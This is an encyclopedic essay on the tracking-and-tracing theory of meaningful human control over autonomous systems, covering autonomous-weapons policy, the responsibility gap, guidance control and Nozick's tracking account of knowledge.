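# Tracking and Tracing: A Theory of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems

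## The demand for meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

Meaningful human control is human control over a system that is sufficient to ground moral responsibility for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. It has since spread to other machines that act with little supervision; Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* mentions self-driving cars and AI in medicine. For several years the phrase had wide support but no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.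 Their theory responds to a demand from arms control and draws on an older philosophical puzzle about who is responsible when a machine does harm that nobody chose.

### How the phrase arose

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, assured the House of Lords that British weapons would always operate under human control. His ministry had been less definite in a 2011 doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", the ministry wrote, and could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

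Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, published the paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). It objected that a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so even a fully autonomous weapon would be under human control in some thin sense. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed requirements for it, without claiming the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects.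 A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 specified individual attacks because it thought control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each call for fresh consideration.

The idea of human control over weapons was older than the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found the idea in a 2010 statement by arms control experts and in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, but credited Article 36 with the full phrase. The phrase caught on quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes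 UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Meaningful human control was a major theme in May 2014, when states first discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Some of the phrase's appeal was practical. UNIDIR pointed out that governments and the public could use it whatever their technical knowledge, and without having to predict how robotics would develop. But speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, the weapon as a whole, or only its critical functions.

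Crootof (2016), a legal scholar, showed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that states could all endorse the principle while disagreeing widely about what it requires. One state might require informed human approval of every action the weapon takes, another might accept an operator who can watch and veto, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient. Crootof saw some merit in this vagueness, since states often find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. Roff and Moyes, in a briefing paper for Article 36, went further and treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed collective definition.

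Others thought the vagueness did harm. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that the phrase, if left undefined, could become a catchphrase that seems to settle questions it leaves open, and could lead to bad policy if diplomats wrote it into agreements. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) likewise called the term too vague to be of practical use, because some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would say that an engineer who coded part of the targeting software years before had meaningful control.

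Even so, the people who used the phrase shared the worry that if a weapon struck the wrong target and no human had chosen that target, there might be nobody accountable for the deaths. Horowitz and Scharre put this worry first among the motives for the principle.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had described this worry before the campaigners took it up. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as specified, the operator is responsible, because the operator knows from the manual what it will do and accepts this by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is responsible. Both rules rest on the principle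 that people are responsible only for what they control.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy, which can change how it walks through experience. Its software settles on a gallop by trial and error, because galloping makes the battery last longer. While galloping around the apartment, the robot runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the parents only switched on a toy. The injury can't be blamed on a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn.

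Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like these, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He did not think better engineering or closer supervision would close the gap. The maker of a learning elevator system may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but still be unable to control whether it strands an executive on the 34th floor one afternoon. Human supervision is not a general solution either, because people want such machines precisely where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one. Matthias did not consider giving up the machines realistic, so he concluded that moral practice and legislation would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

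The robot dog example is stronger evidence of a gap in blame than of a gap in responsibility as a whole. The owner of a living dog cannot predict its every move either, yet few people would infer that the owner owes nothing to a child the dog injures. Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes this difference easy to miss.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war, where the stakes are higher and blame is harder to set aside. In his example, an autonomous aircraft that has not malfunctioned deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signaled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected each.

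The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from its surroundings can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compared blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He agreed that the commanding officer can be held responsible for existing weapons, since an officer who orders artillery fire, for example, accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. But he argued that this becomes unfair to the extent that the machine chooses its own targets, because the officer then answers for decisions that he or she did not control. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished.

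Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act with enough independence that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. He argued that justice in the conduct of war requires that someone can be justly held responsible for the deaths, both out of respect for the enemy and because the prosecution of war crimes depends on it. He concluded that using such weapons at all would be unethical. The argument applies only to machines with a good deal of autonomy, and Sparrow thought the weapons of his own day raised no new problem of this kind.

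Some philosophers deny that there are responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, names Köhler and colleagues, Simpson and Müller, and Tigard among them. Schieman, replying to Sparrow, argues that an autonomous weapon has the role of a tool and deserves neither praise nor blame, and that our moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame when the weapon kills wrongly. The decisions made before the harm lend support to this view, since people built the machine, approved it and sent it out. Even Matthias conceded in a footnote that the elevator maker might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning. Philosophers still disagree about how far the machine's own learning and choosing weakens the link between those earlier decisions and the later harm. The demand for control holds either way because, as Veluwenkamp notes,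 even if there are no gaps, designers still have to make sure that the right person has the control that responsibility requires.

### Why presence is not control

An obvious remedy is to keep a person involved in every decision. Sparrow accepted that this would avoid his dilemma for a time, but he expected the speed of combat and weak communication links to force the person out again. He also noticed that a fighter pilot may have the last word on whether to fire, but decide based on icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. If the sorting is wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

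Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven generalized this doubt. A person can be present and able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. Sparrow's pilot, who can hold fire but has no influence on the sorting, seems to be in this position. A person may also lack the information or the options to make a difference. The standard example, which they took from Horowitz and Scharre, is an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Crootof called such an operator a human rubber stamp and probably a legal and moral scapegoat.

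The remaining reason is that people who make a real and intentional causal contribution may still lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or be unable to judge what the system can do. For example, someone who overestimates a machine may use it deliberately and cause a result they could not have foreseen.

Governments cannot solve this problem by decree. Some forms of legal liability require little more than causal control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that if a ministry simply names an officer to answer for whatever the weapon does, the attribution may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. They also found that earlier proposals conflicted, and saw no good way to judge between them without an account of what control is for. Some writers insisted that a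 human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while another thought that proper planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures could be enough.

### Compatibilism and the two conditions

"Tracking and Tracing" bases its account of meaningful human control on the philosophy of free will, which asks what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires a special power to decide that escapes the causal influence of genes, brain, upbringing and circumstance. Those who believe humans have this power are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to politics. Sceptics believe that nobody has it and that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, even if those causes determine them. Hobbes and Hume thought it was enough that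 an action came from the person's own desires and character and that nobody had forced it. Present-day compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control, because the actions of a person with a serious mental disorder may still come from that person's desires.

Compatibilism suits a theory of machines because it ties responsibility to the kind of process that leads to an action, and part of that process can run through a machine. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, every decision people handed to a machine might seem to fall outside anyone's responsibility, a result Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to avoid. The contrast may be a little overdrawn, since a libertarian could reply that the free choice to deploy a machine carries responsibility for what it foreseeably does. Present-day compatibilism has the further advantage of requiring more than causal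 power. The older view would count the operator who pushes the button as acting freely, since the push is the operator's own and nobody forced it.

The theory does not commit to any one compatibilist account as correct. It takes John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's notion of guidance control as a promising starting point and draws two conditions from it. The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if these changed. The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The robot dog appears to fail the tracking condition, since its gait responds to the state of its battery but not to anyone's reasons for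 keeping a child safe.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They did not claim that the two together are sufficient, and they did not think that such control guarantees good conduct. In one of their examples, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as plainly guilty.

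## From one person's decisions to systems of people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza developed guidance control to explain when people are responsible for their own actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to change the theory in several places to apply it to a weapon or a car, and some later objections to tracking and tracing concern those changes.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza set out their theory in the 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, where they distinguish two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if they could really have chosen and acted otherwise. A person has guidance control if they steer their own behaviour in a certain way, whether or not they had an alternative. Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, and rely on a type of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised. Alasti (2024), in *Artificial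 Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, gives a version in which a neuroscientist secretly puts a device in a man's brain that will make him go to work if he finds good reason to stay at home. The man goes to work for reasons of his own, and the device does nothing. He could not have stayed at home, but he still seems responsible for going.

The example also shows why Fischer and Ravizza apply their conditions to mechanisms instead of persons. With the device in place, no reason could have kept the man at home, so he himself does not seem responsive to reasons. But the ordinary deliberation that actually took him to work is responsive to them, and Fischer and Ravizza call a process of this kind a mechanism. In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state the definition: a person exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the person's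 own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

Moderate reasons-responsiveness combines a capacity to recognise reasons (receptivity) with a capacity to turn them into choices and actions (reactivity). Receptivity must be regular, which means that the person recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a range of possible situations where the same kind of mechanism operates, and that these situations form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have recognised that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the buyer is not responsible for the purchase unless something makes sense of this pattern. The person must also be able to recognise some moral reasons.

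Reactivity can be much weaker. The person need only recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and act on it, in one possible situation, and the reason need not be moral. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them.

Many commentators reject this claim, and phobias show why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobe who accepts that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but finds this extremely difficult. They treat him as lacking guidance control, but Fischer and Ravizza's definition probably does not support this. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) discusses a similar character, Fred, invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred has not left his house in ten years, but he would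 leave if it were on fire. That one situation satisfies weak reactivity, so Fred counts as responsible for staying in. Mele thought this was the wrong result, and Fischer was open to a stronger reactivity requirement that would avoid it.

The other half of guidance control is ownership. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which Fischer and Ravizza understand as acquiring certain beliefs, typically in the course of a moral education. Ownership has three parts:

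- The person sees that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
- The person accepts that they are a fair target for what Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude.
- Both of these views rest on the person's evidence in an appropriate way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person knows the toss is random and chose to rely on it, so they cannot blame the coin when others object to the result.

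The ownership condition excludes brainwashing, indoctrination and subliminal persuasion, where a person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that the person has grounds not to regard as their own. Addiction is harder to classify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list it with phobias, as a failure to respond to reasons. In a reply to critics, Fischer and Ravizza described an addict who takes a drug because he knows it is futile to resist. They thought that, if he was not to blame for becoming addicted, he was not responsible, because he was passive towards his own behaviour. Fischer later explained this by saying that such an addict fails the first part of the ownership condition.

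The second part of ownership may be the least secure. Another of Mele's characters, Phil, is responsible by every ordinary standard but, influenced by the philosopher Ted Honderich, no longer sees himself as a fair target for praise or blame. The theory therefore implies that Phil is not responsible for what he does. Fischer was unsure what to say about Phil and was willing to consider dropping the second part. This matters for machines because half of the tracing condition comes from this second part.

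### Extending the mechanism

Since Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to mechanisms, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could extend those conditions by including devices in the mechanism. They supported this step with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended-mind thesis, which holds that things outside the brain can be part of a person's mind. Alasti explains that a notebook, for example, can be part of the mind of someone with Alzheimer's disease who depends on it. If a mind can extend into a notebook, the mechanism behind a decision might also extend into a car's software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if we consider autonomous systems part of the mechanisms through which people act, guidance control can provide the basis for an account of control over those systems.

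For this wider mechanism, reasons-responsiveness becomes tracking and ownership becomes tracing. Tracking applies to the whole system, including the operators, the devices and the interfaces between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it using conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

| Element | Guidance control | Tracking and tracing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Processes within one person | People, devices and interfaces | Changed |
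| Test of responsiveness | Behaviour across possible situations | Behaviour across possible situations | Kept |
| Receptivity and reactivity | Two capacities with different thresholds | Sufficient response to the relevant reasons | Separate thresholds dropped |
| Understanding of effects | The person sees that their choices affect the world | Someone can understand the system's capabilities and effects | Changed |
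| Exposure to blame | The person accepts being a fair target | The same individual can understand that others may rightly react to them | Weakened |
| Evidence | The person's views rest on evidence | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| Logical status | Necessary and sufficient for guidance control | Necessary for meaningful human control | Weakened |

The wider mechanism has an old problem. To ask what the same kind of mechanism would have done in other situations, we have to know what makes it the same kind. The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer and Ravizza could avoid this problem by asking whether the agent, as they actually were, was responsive to reasons. Fischer was open to this, although he suspected that the same problem would return for agents. The change may do no harm in a theory of individual people, but a theory of machines could hardly adopt it, because a sociotechnical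 system (devices together with the people, environment, rules and institutions through which they work) is not a single agent. Engineers can at least identify which version of the software a car was running, while no one can do the equivalent for a brain. The organisation around the car may be much harder to identify.

### When the reasons belong to someone else

In the cases that Fischer and Ravizza mainly discuss, the same person has the reasons, owns the mechanism and is responsible. With a self-driving car, these roles can be divided among several people. The car may respond to the reasons that legislators had for the traffic rules, through software that a manufacturer wrote, while the driver is responsible for the journey. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system need not track its operator's reasons in all circumstances if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other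 people, such as designers or legislators.

This fits awkwardly with the paper's treatment of brainwashing, where the person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons but not to the person's own. A driver whose car follows the legislators' reasons seems in a similar position.

Alasti generalizes the objection in the Journal of Philosophical Theological Research. In his view, Fischer and Ravizza stated that the mechanism must be the agent's own, but only assumed that the reasons were too. That assumption is natural for people but need not hold for AI. A system might respond only to moral reasons that belong to nobody in particular, and then meeting the tracking condition would not identify anyone responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022) had already raised a related problem about reasons that are the same for everyone.

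Alasti's solution depends on how one understands tracing. On one reading, tracing means following an event's causes back to an intentional act, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink, and holding whoever performed that act responsible. Alasti objects that the causal history may not contain a single act of this kind. He prefers a reading on which responsibility depends on the person and others coming to believe, over time, that the mechanism belongs to that person. Two identical chains of causes could then differ in who is responsible, because someone had taken responsibility in only one of them. Alasti adds that people can take on reasons in the same way. If a person accepts a set of moral reasons as their own, through a social process involving others, it does not matter that the reasons were not theirs at first.

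This also seems to be the best reply to the comparison with brainwashing, since a driver can knowingly accept the mechanism and a victim of brainwashing never did. The coin toss partly supports this reply. The person who tosses the coin owns the result because they knowingly relied on it, even though the coin does not respond to anyone's reasons. So ownership can come from adopting a procedure, but a coin would still fail the tracking condition.

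However, if shared beliefs are enough to make a mechanism someone's own, a ministry could perhaps create those beliefs by announcing that a certain officer is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned against this. The third part of ownership would help, because it also requires the officer's belief to rest on appropriate evidence, and an announcement alone hardly seems sufficient. Tracing has no separate requirement for evidence, although it does require someone who can understand the system. Alasti claims to have solved the problem only in theory. He leaves open which social conditions would make this kind of acceptance good enough, and expects social arrangements to lag behind the technology for lack of information.

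### Blind spots in people and machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make Fischer and Ravizza's condition stricter, requiring the agent both to recognise strong reasons and to act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. This explains why they could treat the agoraphobe as a clear case. They had good reason to raise the bar for reactivity, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian in just one possible situation would meet the original one. The lower bar is tolerable for people only if someone who can act on one strong reason can act on any other. This is not a safe assumption about a car, which might brake reliably in daylight and fail at night.

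Regular receptivity also has a weakness. Todd and Tognazzini imagine that a man called Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. If his pattern of recognition is regular enough, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see the reason against it. If the pattern is too odd to count as regular, the theory implies that he would not be responsible for slapping someone else either, such as Jessica, even though he can see that her pain is a reason not to. One repair they propose is to require that the agent can recognise the reason that is actually present.

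Blind spots like Tony's are strange in a person but would not be surprising in a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as a piece of the sky. The car may well have detected most other vehicles. The tracking condition seems better suited to such cases than regular receptivity, because it concerns the reasons relevant in the circumstances. This comes close to the repair that Todd and Tognazzini propose. But while Tony's blind spot excuses him, a car's blind spot does not excuse an engineer who knew about it and released the car anyway.

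Although the separate thresholds are gone, the distinction between receptivity and reactivity is still useful. A car that never detects a child needs a different repair from one that detects the child and fails to stop. The two capacities can also belong to different parts of the system. An engineer recognises that a child's safety is a reason to stop, and the car does the stopping, whether or not it can recognise reasons itself. The tracking condition permits this division because it applies to the whole system of people and machines. But an engineer can provide only for reasons they foresee, while a human driver can recognise a new one on the road.

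### Whether the account needs the extended mind

Alasti reads the extended-mind thesis as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's explanation of how a device can belong to a person. On this reading, an autonomous weapon could be part of a soldier's cognition, and a car's software part of the driver's. Taken literally, the thesis seems to create more problems than it solves. A notebook may have a single user, but many engineers, owners and regulators are involved with a fleet of cars, and it is unclear whose mind the fleet would extend. If the software were part of the driver's mind, it would presumably already be the driver's own, which would leave the tracing condition little to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly think the condition does test something, since they doubt that military commanders currently meet it.

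Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could more safely rely on an analogy, saying that a process running through people and devices resembles deliberation in the relevant respects without claiming that it is part of anyone's mind. But they would then need a separate argument that the resemblance is close enough to ground responsibility.

Fischer and Ravizza's work may provide a better way to move from one person's decisions to larger systems, because their theory also covers the consequences of actions. They distinguish the inner path that leads to a bodily movement from the outer path that leads from the movement to an event in the world. In one of their examples, John sees a child drowning and walks on because he does not want to make the effort. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in, so Fischer and Ravizza think he is not responsible for the child not being saved.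 In a second version, the sharks are in a pen, and a man would release them only if he saw John jump. Fischer and Ravizza think John is responsible in this version. Ginet disagrees and sees no difference in John's control between the two cases.

Even if Ginet is right about John, the example shows that Fischer and Ravizza already took account of processes outside the person without having to treat the sharks as part of John's mind. An autonomous system could be part of the outer path in the same way. This would be only a partial solution, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, selects its own targets, and a theory of consequences would need further conditions for outer paths of that kind. Tracking could be one of those conditions.

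## The tracking condition as a test of what would happen if things were different

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" from the theory of knowledge in Robert Nozick's 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. For Nozick, a belief tracks the truth if the person would have believed something else had the facts been different. The tracking condition similarly covers how a system would have behaved in situations that never happened, as well as how it behaved in those that did. A record of good results is therefore not enough to show that a system meets the condition.

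### Nozick's four conditions

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can fit this definition and still be true only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from tennis. You are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to the kitchen for coffee. When you come back, Federer is serving a match point, so you switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play while you were away, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

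Nozick wanted a definition that excludes this kind of luck. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged version of his account, a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

The tennis viewer would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost, and so fails condition 3. Condition 4 does not follow from the first two, as Nozick shows by imagining a person floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. The belief is true, and he would not have it if he were outside, so condition 3 holds. However, the operators could just as well have given him the opposite belief, so condition 4 fails. For a detector, condition 3 rules out false alarms and condition 4 rules out misses.

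These conditions cover only close possibilities, as Baumann (2008) notes in *Is Knowledge Safe?*. To check condition 3, we take the situations in which p is false but which are otherwise most like the actual one, and see whether S still believes p.

Nozick also had to account for the method someone uses to form a belief. A grandmother sees her grandson running around and knows that he is well. If he were ill, he would stay at home and the family would tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, explains that Nozick dealt with this case by holding the method fixed. If the grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him, she would not believe that he was well.

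Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this version to a military system used to detect whether children are present at a target. The system would indicate children if there were any, and would not if there were none. Tracking also depends on what people know about the system. Suppose a fuel gauge always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew that knows about the error can still use the gauge to track the fuel, but a new crew that doesn't know cannot.

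### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

The system must respond to the relevant human reasons as well as to facts, and it must act on those reasons. Suppose the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, with no children present. They could then be a legitimate target, which may change the commander's reasons, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

In this example the reasons change because the facts do, but reasons can also change while the physical facts stay the same. If a town lowers the speed limit outside a school, a self-driving car should slow down even though the road and the children are the same. A car could also track the facts but not the reasons, detecting every cyclist accurately and still passing them too closely because its software gives little weight to their safety. A car whose software gave their safety more weight might mistake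 a cyclist for a road sign, and that error would prevent it from acting on the reasons. Whose reasons count is a separate question, as is whether a device can respond to reasons in any richer sense than this.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system without this double responsiveness is not under meaningful human control, even if it works efficiently and achieves something morally worthy. They compare such a system to a person under the influence of a potent drug, whose mind causes their behaviour but who has no rational control over it.

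### Why accuracy does not show tracking

The paper's main illustration is a program that learns to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow in the background. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 500 photos of each animal, with snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. A classifier that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow gets 475 of each right, a score of 95%. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that snow is behind 5% of the wolves and 95% of the huskies, the same classifier gets only 25 of each right, a score of 5%. Another classifier that used the features of the animals, and made random errors 5% of the time, would score about 95% on both sets, so we couldn't choose between the two classifiers by their scores on the original photos.

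Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the classifier to label both animals correctly in "a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with green vegetation. This requirement is stronger than Nozick's. Suppose huskies in some region never go near snow. The closest situation in which the animal is not a wolf may then be one with a husky on grass, which the snow classifier labels correctly. The classifier could therefore pass condition 3 in that region without using any feature of the animal. So the example depends heavily on the demand for variety, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added to Nozick's account.

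Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the example from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who trained this classifier badly on purpose. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Given 60 more photos, the classifier labelled each one "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not mention that the flaw was deliberate. They also say the classifier labels new pictures unfailingly, although the experiment included two that it got wrong.

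Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice the flaw. They showed ten predictions, including the two errors, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

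The experiment therefore doesn't show how often machines learn such shortcuts on their own. Another result from Ribeiro and colleagues is more useful here because nobody planted the flaw. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. The posts contained clues, such as headers and authors' names, that do not carry over to other texts. When the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing between the two versions by their scores on the posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

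Testing what a classifier would do without the snow is also harder than it sounds, because a test can fail to change what it is meant to change. One way is to cover part of an image and see how the prediction changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that if the covering has the average colour of the snow, the result is an off-white patch that still looks like snow, and questions the conclusion about the husky photo partly for this reason. This fault seems more likely to hide a dependence on snow than to suggest one that isn't there, and Ribeiro and colleagues had in any case built the link with snow into the training photos.

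### How much responsiveness is enough

Many machine-learning systems work with probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. Read strictly, the claim "if a child were present, the system would detect it" is false of any system with even a small chance of missing a child. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not want to exclude such systems. They say that a system should respond to the world in a satisfactory way, and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, though they do not give a figure.

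The right level of responsiveness depends on the setting. "Tracking and Tracing" holds that a service robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop. The range of reasons a system must respond to also varies, so a self-driving car may be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict.

The reliability threshold has to apply to each kind of circumstance that matters morally, because a system can have high average reliability and still always fail in one of them. A car that detects 99% of pedestrians might miss people at random, or it might miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians. False alarms and misses may also need different thresholds. A weapon system that wrongly reports children may cause its users to call off a lawful attack, whereas one that overlooks children may kill them.

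Statistics cannot settle how finely to divide the circumstances or how many errors to accept in each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge a wider version of this problem. People who agree that tracking is necessary may still disagree about whether a system tracks, because they disagree about the norms and values it should follow. This disagreement is probably unavoidable, but it means that a manufacturer cannot prove by measurement alone that its car meets the condition.

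### Changing the surroundings

Designers can sometimes meet the condition without improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a car that cannot safely interact with pedestrians and cyclists. They argue that the car may still be under meaningful human control if planners provide separate lanes that prevent such interactions.

Goldman's (1976) barn example in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* helps to explain why. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Normally we would say he knows it is a barn. But if the district is full of papier-mâché copies that look exactly like barns from the road, he does not seem to know, because a copy would have fooled him too. Nozick adds that copies in another country need not matter. Only Henry's surroundings differ between these cases. Removing the copies would help him as much as better eyesight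 would, and separate lanes help the car in the same way.

The lanes help to the extent that they make the dangerous encounter unlikely. A cyclist could easily stray across a painted line into the car's path. A wall makes this much less likely, as long as someone maintains it. If the owner took the car onto ordinary streets, it might no longer be under meaningful human control, even though the car itself had not changed.

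The tracking condition applies to the whole sociotechnical system, so it can be met even when the car itself does not respond to cyclists. A car in a walled lane never meets them, but the planners who built the lane did respond to the cyclists' safety. If cyclists came to need that road, the planners could change the layout or withdraw the cars. Such a response takes months, so it works only where circumstances change slowly and someone remains in charge of the surroundings.

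### Counterexamples to Nozick

Nozick's theory has many critics, and the tracking condition could have inherited its faults. It is partly protected because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that tracking is necessary for control, while Nozick wanted his conditions to be necessary and jointly sufficient for knowledge. Their claim therefore allows for a system that tracks reasons without being under control, whereas a belief that tracks the truth without being knowledge is a problem for Nozick.

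Barrington describes a belief of this kind. A patient chooses a medical test despite overwhelming evidence that it is unreliable. By an extraordinary coincidence, the evidence is misleading and the test is very accurate. The patient's belief in the result tracks the truth, but Barrington argues that it is not knowledge. He concedes that philosophers who give evidence less importance may disagree. In *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, Adams and Clarke discuss a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which a scientist tests a drug without a placebo group and happens to be right that it works. They defend Nozick by arguing that the scientist knows the drug works and lacks only confirmation.

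Whatever the right view of knowledge, this would be a poor standard for releasing a car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's full statement of the tracking condition is stricter, because it requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. Their shorter design guideline omits these words and requires only that the system can track reasons on enough occasions, so an untested system could meet it by luck.

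Cases where someone seems to know something without tracking it are a more serious problem, because they suggest that tracking is not even necessary for knowledge. In Kripke's version of the barn example, as Adams and Clarke retell it, Peg is looking at a red barn, and people can make fake barns of any colour except red. On Nozick's conditions, she knows that there is a red barn. But she does not know that there is a barn, because if there had not been one, she might have seen a white fake and believed it was real. It seems absurd that she could know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

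A similar result about control is much less absurd. Suppose a car always brakes for red barriers but often misses grey ones. It tracks red barriers without tracking barriers in general, and that is an accurate description of a dangerous car. We expect people to know the obvious consequences of what they know, but we have no such expectation about what a machine responds to. The example does show, however, that whether the car tracks the reason to stop depends on how we describe that reason. Here the reason is that there is a barrier, whatever its colour, so the car does not respond to it well enough.

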